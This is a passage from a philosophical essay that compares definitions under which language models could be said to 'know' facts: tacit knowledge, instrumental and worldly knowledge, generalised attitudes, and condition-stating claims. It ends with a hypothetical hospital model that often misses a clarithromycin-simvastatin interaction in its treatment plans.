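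Finally, the definition should allow comparisons with people and animals. If it mentioned the layers of a neural network, "knows" would mean different things in "the model knows" and "the dog knows." Ernest Sosa's theory allows the comparison. He counts a belief as "animal knowledge" if it is true because the believer is competent, and he extends this to actual animals. Knowing something "full well" also requires a perspective on how one came to believe it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) applies this distinction to results that machines pass only to each other, and argues that they are animal knowledge at most. On Sosa's view that would still be knowledge, so the argument doesn't support the claim that machines know nothing.

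### Can a definition leave consciousness open?

*Biology and Gettier's Paradox* (Munévar, 2019) argues that philosophers have wrongly assumed that knowledge must be conscious, explicit and linguistic. Ordinary usage partly supports this, since we say that a sleeping woman knows her address. One could reply that she knows it because she can consciously recall it when awake, and that machines may not be able to consciously recall anything.

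Philosophers disagree in the same way about understanding. Someone may learn that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn gives her a much better grasp of the difference. Chen and colleagues mention the view that conscious imagination of this kind is essential to understanding, or at least to one kind of it. They treat consciousness as a requirement that a definition can include or leave out.

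A definition of knowledge that leaves out consciousness lets researchers test what a model knows without first settling whether it is conscious. Someone who thinks knowledge requires consciousness can still add that condition, and it will be clear that the disagreement is about consciousness, not the test results.

### Keeping the human concept or giving up the word

The simplest policy is to keep the concept of knowledge that people already use and accept what it implies about language models. Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue in *LLMs don't know anything* that language models don't have knowledge in this sense. They object, among other things, that crediting language models with knowledge treats them as agents when they are only models. For example, a forecaster may learn from a weather model that it will rain, but few people would say the model knows that.

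The blog post *Large Language Epistemology* also concludes that models don't know things in the traditional sense, because they lack firm beliefs. Its evidence is that chatbots usually back down when a user challenges them, while people defend their firm beliefs. This is a good reason to doubt that a model has firm beliefs if it always backs down, but not all models do. ChatGPT kept to algebra when two researchers tried to lead it into the slave boy's mistake. People also sometimes back down to a teacher or a boss without changing their minds.

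Keeping the human concept of knowledge doesn't settle whether language models know things. Cappelen and Dever also use it, and they conclude that ChatGPT knows a great deal. According to Millière and Buckner, disputes about what language models can do stem from deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which using words in the ordinary way would not resolve.

Denying that language models know anything also puts a model that is nearly always right in the same category as one that makes everything up. *Large Language Epistemology* avoids this by separating knowledge from reliability. A textbook knows nothing, but people trust it if they trust its authors. A chatbot has no particular set of authors to trust, so its users need another way to describe how reliable it is.

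The opposite policy is to stop saying that models know things and to report only test results, such as "answered 95 of 100 questions correctly". People can check such a report without agreeing on what a belief is. However, they usually care about a test because of what it implies for questions that weren't on it, and this depends on how the system produced its answers. Someone choosing between the two falling-object programs by score would pick the one that can't handle two and a half seconds. Reporting only scores also makes it harder to compare models with people. If a hospital says that its doctors know a fact and that its model scored 95 per cent, nobody can tell which is better until the doctors take the same test.

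### A single cause behind many answers

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes a definition of knowing that requires more than a test score but less than human knowledge. She adapts an account of "tacit knowledge" that the philosopher Martin Davies published in 1990.

Davies contrasted tacit knowledge with two alternatives. Some older AI programs had explicit knowledge, because they stored statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and looked them up. Other systems merely conform to a rule. If a program correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs, its answers may fit the rule that cats have pointy ears, but they may fit the rule that cats have slit pupils just as well. A system has tacit knowledge if it doesn't store the rule as a statement but a single internal cause produces all the answers that depend on it. Davies set three conditions:

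1. The system's inputs and outputs stand for things in the world.
2. One internal mechanism is responsible for all the answers that turn on the same fact.
3. All the inputs about that fact share a feature that sets off the mechanism.

The second condition distinguishes tacit knowledge from memorisation. Suppose two networks both answer "Paris" to a dozen differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. One uses a single mechanism for all twelve questions, and the other has memorised twelve separate question-answer pairs. Researchers can tell the networks apart by altering them. Changing the mechanism in the first network should change all twelve answers, while changing one memorised pair in the second should change only one.

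Kevin Meng and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They located the part of the network that seemed to store a fact and edited that part. The edited model usually gave the new answer to reworded questions, while most of its answers about other things stayed the same. In one of Budding's examples, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin responded that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

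Davies himself denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. He thought they failed the third condition, because a network represents coffee slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no exact feature. Budding relaxes the condition. She thinks it is enough for the network to represent similar inputs similarly and then process them similarly. This seems reasonable, but it makes the case for tacit knowledge depend heavily on editing experiments, since similar inputs could still set off different mechanisms.

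Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread to related answers or changed unrelated ones. Peter Hase and colleagues also found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well as editing the part where the fact seemed to be stored. An edit may therefore override the original mechanism instead of changing it. If so, its success is weak evidence of how the model stored the fact.

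Even with better evidence, a single cause wouldn't be enough for knowledge. The edited model may have a single cause for its answers about the Eiffel Tower, but those answers are false, so truth has to be a separate condition. A single cause doesn't exclude luck either. Budding describes an image-recognition program that identified horses correctly by detecting a watermark that was on every picture of a horse in its training set. That one mechanism may have produced all of its correct answers.

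Whether a model has tacit knowledge also depends on which of its answers one expects to share a cause. GPT-3, for example, could answer questions that followed the order in which it had learned invented facts, but not questions that reversed that order. Its answers to the first set may have had a single cause that did not extend to the second. On Davies's account, GPT-3 could then have tacit knowledge relative to the first set of questions but not relative to both sets together.

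Some philosophers doubt that tacit knowledge is knowledge. They point out that a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state it. She also uses the rule only to form and understand sentences, whereas she can use a belief for many purposes. Budding sets this debate aside and keeps the term "tacit knowledge" mainly because other researchers use it.

### Abilities and models of the world

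Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge. One is what they call "instrumental knowledge", which a system has of a true proposition because of its abilities. For a language model, these abilities include giving coherent answers and performing a wide range of tasks. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model does this by inferring what kind of task a text poses, such as summarising or translating, and predicting the next words accordingly.

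"Worldly knowledge" also requires a world model, an internal structure that matches the objects and causes it represents. For example, most people know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. According to Yildirim and Paul, people grasp this by using a mental model of how objects move when pushed.

When Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 about the ball and the box, it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they changed the ball and box to a sphere and a cube, it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the two phrases were, which works less well for unusual wording. A system that pictured the objects should have answered both versions the same way. GPT-4 is now outdated, so the example is more useful as an explanation of the distinction than as evidence about current models.

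Worldly knowledge comes in degrees. A rough mental picture is enough to predict whether spilled water will run left or right, but not its exact path. Yildirim and Paul expect training to produce detailed world models only where the common tasks in the training text require them. Othello-GPT shows that a network can learn a world model from sequences of moves, but it needed more than a million training examples for a game on an 8 × 8 board. In the study that compared language models' representations of colour words with how people see colours, the correlation was only about 0.2, although people often write about colour and its structure is simple.

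The main weakness of instrumental knowledge is that it excludes too little. Yildirim and Paul attribute it to models whose answers are "often approximately truth-preserving and relevant", but don't say how often or how approximately. Defining knowledge by abilities also brings back the problem of the helper. If a model can answer only after a hint, we have to decide whether it has the ability before we can say whether it has the knowledge.

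The definition of worldly knowledge may exclude too much. When a pharmacist tells a patient not to take two medicines together, the patient knows that they are a bad combination, even if she has little idea what they do in her body. The definition also covers only propositions about things in the real world, such as objects, places and agents, so knowing that 391 is divisible by 17 doesn't count as worldly knowledge even for a person. A model that lacks worldly knowledge of something may therefore still know it as well as many people do.

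### Attitudes without minds

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to describe AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot. Identifying which concepts are active in a system isn't enough, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have the goal of causing one.

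People usually understand beliefs and desires as mental states, and many doubt that AI systems have minds. Chalmers tries to avoid this dispute with "generalised propositional attitudes", which include much simpler states, such as a mouse's internal map of its surroundings or the states of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a target of 70.

He also distinguishes between lasting attitudes, which a network would store in its weights, and attitudes active at a given moment, which would appear in its internal activity. This would explain how a model can answer a question about a fact and then fail to use it in a later task. The attitude would still be stored in the weights, but the later task wouldn't activate it.

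Generalised attitudes are counterparts of belief and desire, so they don't define knowledge. Even a faulty thermostat has an attitude to the temperature, though a false one. Knowledge could be defined as a generalised attitude that is true and reliably formed, but then a working thermostat would know the temperature. If knowledge requires so little, it is hardly interesting that a language model has it.

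Chalmers expects that researchers will have to redesign some concepts for AI, a practice that philosophers call conceptual engineering. He mentions Schwitzgebel's "belief*", a version of belief designed to sidestep questions about consciousness. One could design a matching concept of knowledge, which a system has if

1. the proposition is true,
2. the system represents it as true because of a process that reliably gets such things right, and
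3. the system can use it in several different kinds of task.

The third condition excludes the thermostat, which uses its reading only to switch the heating on or off. A dog could meet the condition by going to its bowl from any room and waiting beside it at mealtimes. The condition would have to specify how many kinds of task are enough and what help is allowed. It might, for example, allow only help that someone could give without knowing the fact.

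The drawback of an engineered concept of knowledge is that it may not answer the original question. Someone who asks whether a model knows something wants to find out whether it has what a knowledgeable person has, not whether it has something else called "knowledge", however useful that concept may be.

### Stating the conditions

A more cautious option is to put the conditions into each claim instead of choosing one meaning of "know". Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone who asks whether a system understands something should specify both the system and what it is supposed to understand, and then check that the evidence fits the claim. They treat these as three separate questions:

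- Does GPT-3.5 understand English?
- Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it step by step?
- Do GPT-4 and that person, as a unit, understand logic problems?

A claim about knowledge could take a similar form, such as "Given plainly worded questions and no hints, this system states p correctly in 95 per cent of cases and uses it correctly in 80 per cent."

This is useful when a model depends on human direction, because people who disagree about whether a hint disqualifies the model can still agree on what the hint was and how much difference it made. Claims of this form also allow comparisons with other species, since researchers can report a dog's success at fetching named objects in the same way. Developers can update the figures after each release without reopening a debate about the nature of knowledge.

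But such a claim is only as reliable as the tests behind it. It doesn't rule out guessing unless someone measures how often a guess would succeed. It also doesn't explain the figures, so it can't show whether they will hold for a new kind of task. It can also be hard to identify the system being described, because, as Chen and colleagues note, some products that look like one model pass questions to several.

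The claim also leaves out part of what people use the word "know" for. A patient who asks whether her doctor knows about her allergy wants to find out whether she can stop worrying. If she were given only a list of success rates, she would still have to decide whether they were high enough. That depends on what is at stake, since a success rate that is fine for a pub quiz may be dangerous in a hospital.

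### A model that forgets a drug interaction

The antibiotic clarithromycin can cause serious muscle damage in people who take simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In a hypothetical example, a hospital tests a model that writes treatment plans. The model answers 95 per cent of direct questions about this interaction correctly. But when a patient takes simvastatin and needs an antibiotic, the model's plans account for the interaction only 40 per cent of the time. Adding "Check for drug interactions" to the request raises this to 90 per cent.

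| Approach | Does the model know about the interaction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the human concept | Disputed | Some say that no model knows anything, and others that answering the question requires knowledge |
| Report only test results | No verdict | The scores are 95, 40 and 90 per cent |
| Tacit knowledge | Perhaps | It depends on whether one internal cause produces the various answers |
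| Instrumental knowledge | Yes | The model usually states the fact when asked, and can do many other tasks |
| Worldly knowledge | Unclear | The test doesn't show whether the model represents what the drugs do in the body |
| Generalised attitudes | No verdict on knowledge | The model probably has a lasting attitude that often stays inactive |
| Engineered concept | Only with the reminder, if one requires reliable use in plans | It usually fails to use the fact without one |
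| State the conditions | No single verdict | It states the fact in 95 per cent of answers, and uses it in 40 per cent of plans, or 90 per cent with a general reminder |

The reminder names neither drug, and someone who had never heard of the interaction could add it to every request. The model must therefore have already had the information and failed to apply it. If the hospital had instead added "Clarithromycin is dangerous with simvastatin", good plans would show only that the model can follow a warning.

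People would probably judge a doctor with the same record similarly. If she explained the interaction correctly in an exam but missed it on a busy ward, most would say she knew about it and forgot to check. If she missed it in six plans out of ten with plenty of time, they might be less sure, and some would say she had only memorized a sentence. So even for a human, there may be no definite answer here under the ordinary concept of knowing.

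The hospital also has to make sure that its figures don't include luck. If it asks only about dangerous combinations, a model that warns against everything will get full marks, so it has to ask about harmless ones too. The plans need a similar check, because the model may leave out clarithromycin for reasons that have nothing to do with simvastatin. Suppose it leaves out the antibiotic in 55 per cent of plans for patients who take simvastatin, and in 25 per cent of plans for otherwise identical patients who don't. If its other reasons apply equally to both groups, the interaction makes the difference in

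$$\frac{0.55 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.40$$

or 40 per cent of the cases in which it could. Someone who simply counted the safe plans would have reported 55 per cent.

Researchers could test for tacit knowledge by editing the model so that it describes the combination as harmless, then checking whether its plans also change. If they do, that is some evidence that the model's answers and plans have a common cause, though the doubts about such edits still apply. If only the direct answers change, the model probably has separate mechanisms for answering questions and writing plans.

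The hospital could also set up its software to add the reminder to every request. The network's weights would stay the same, but the network and its scaffold together would account for the interaction in 90 per cent of plans, without anyone having to add the reminder by hand. A doctor who heard only that "the model" accounts for the interaction in 40 per cent of plans would then underestimate the system she was using.
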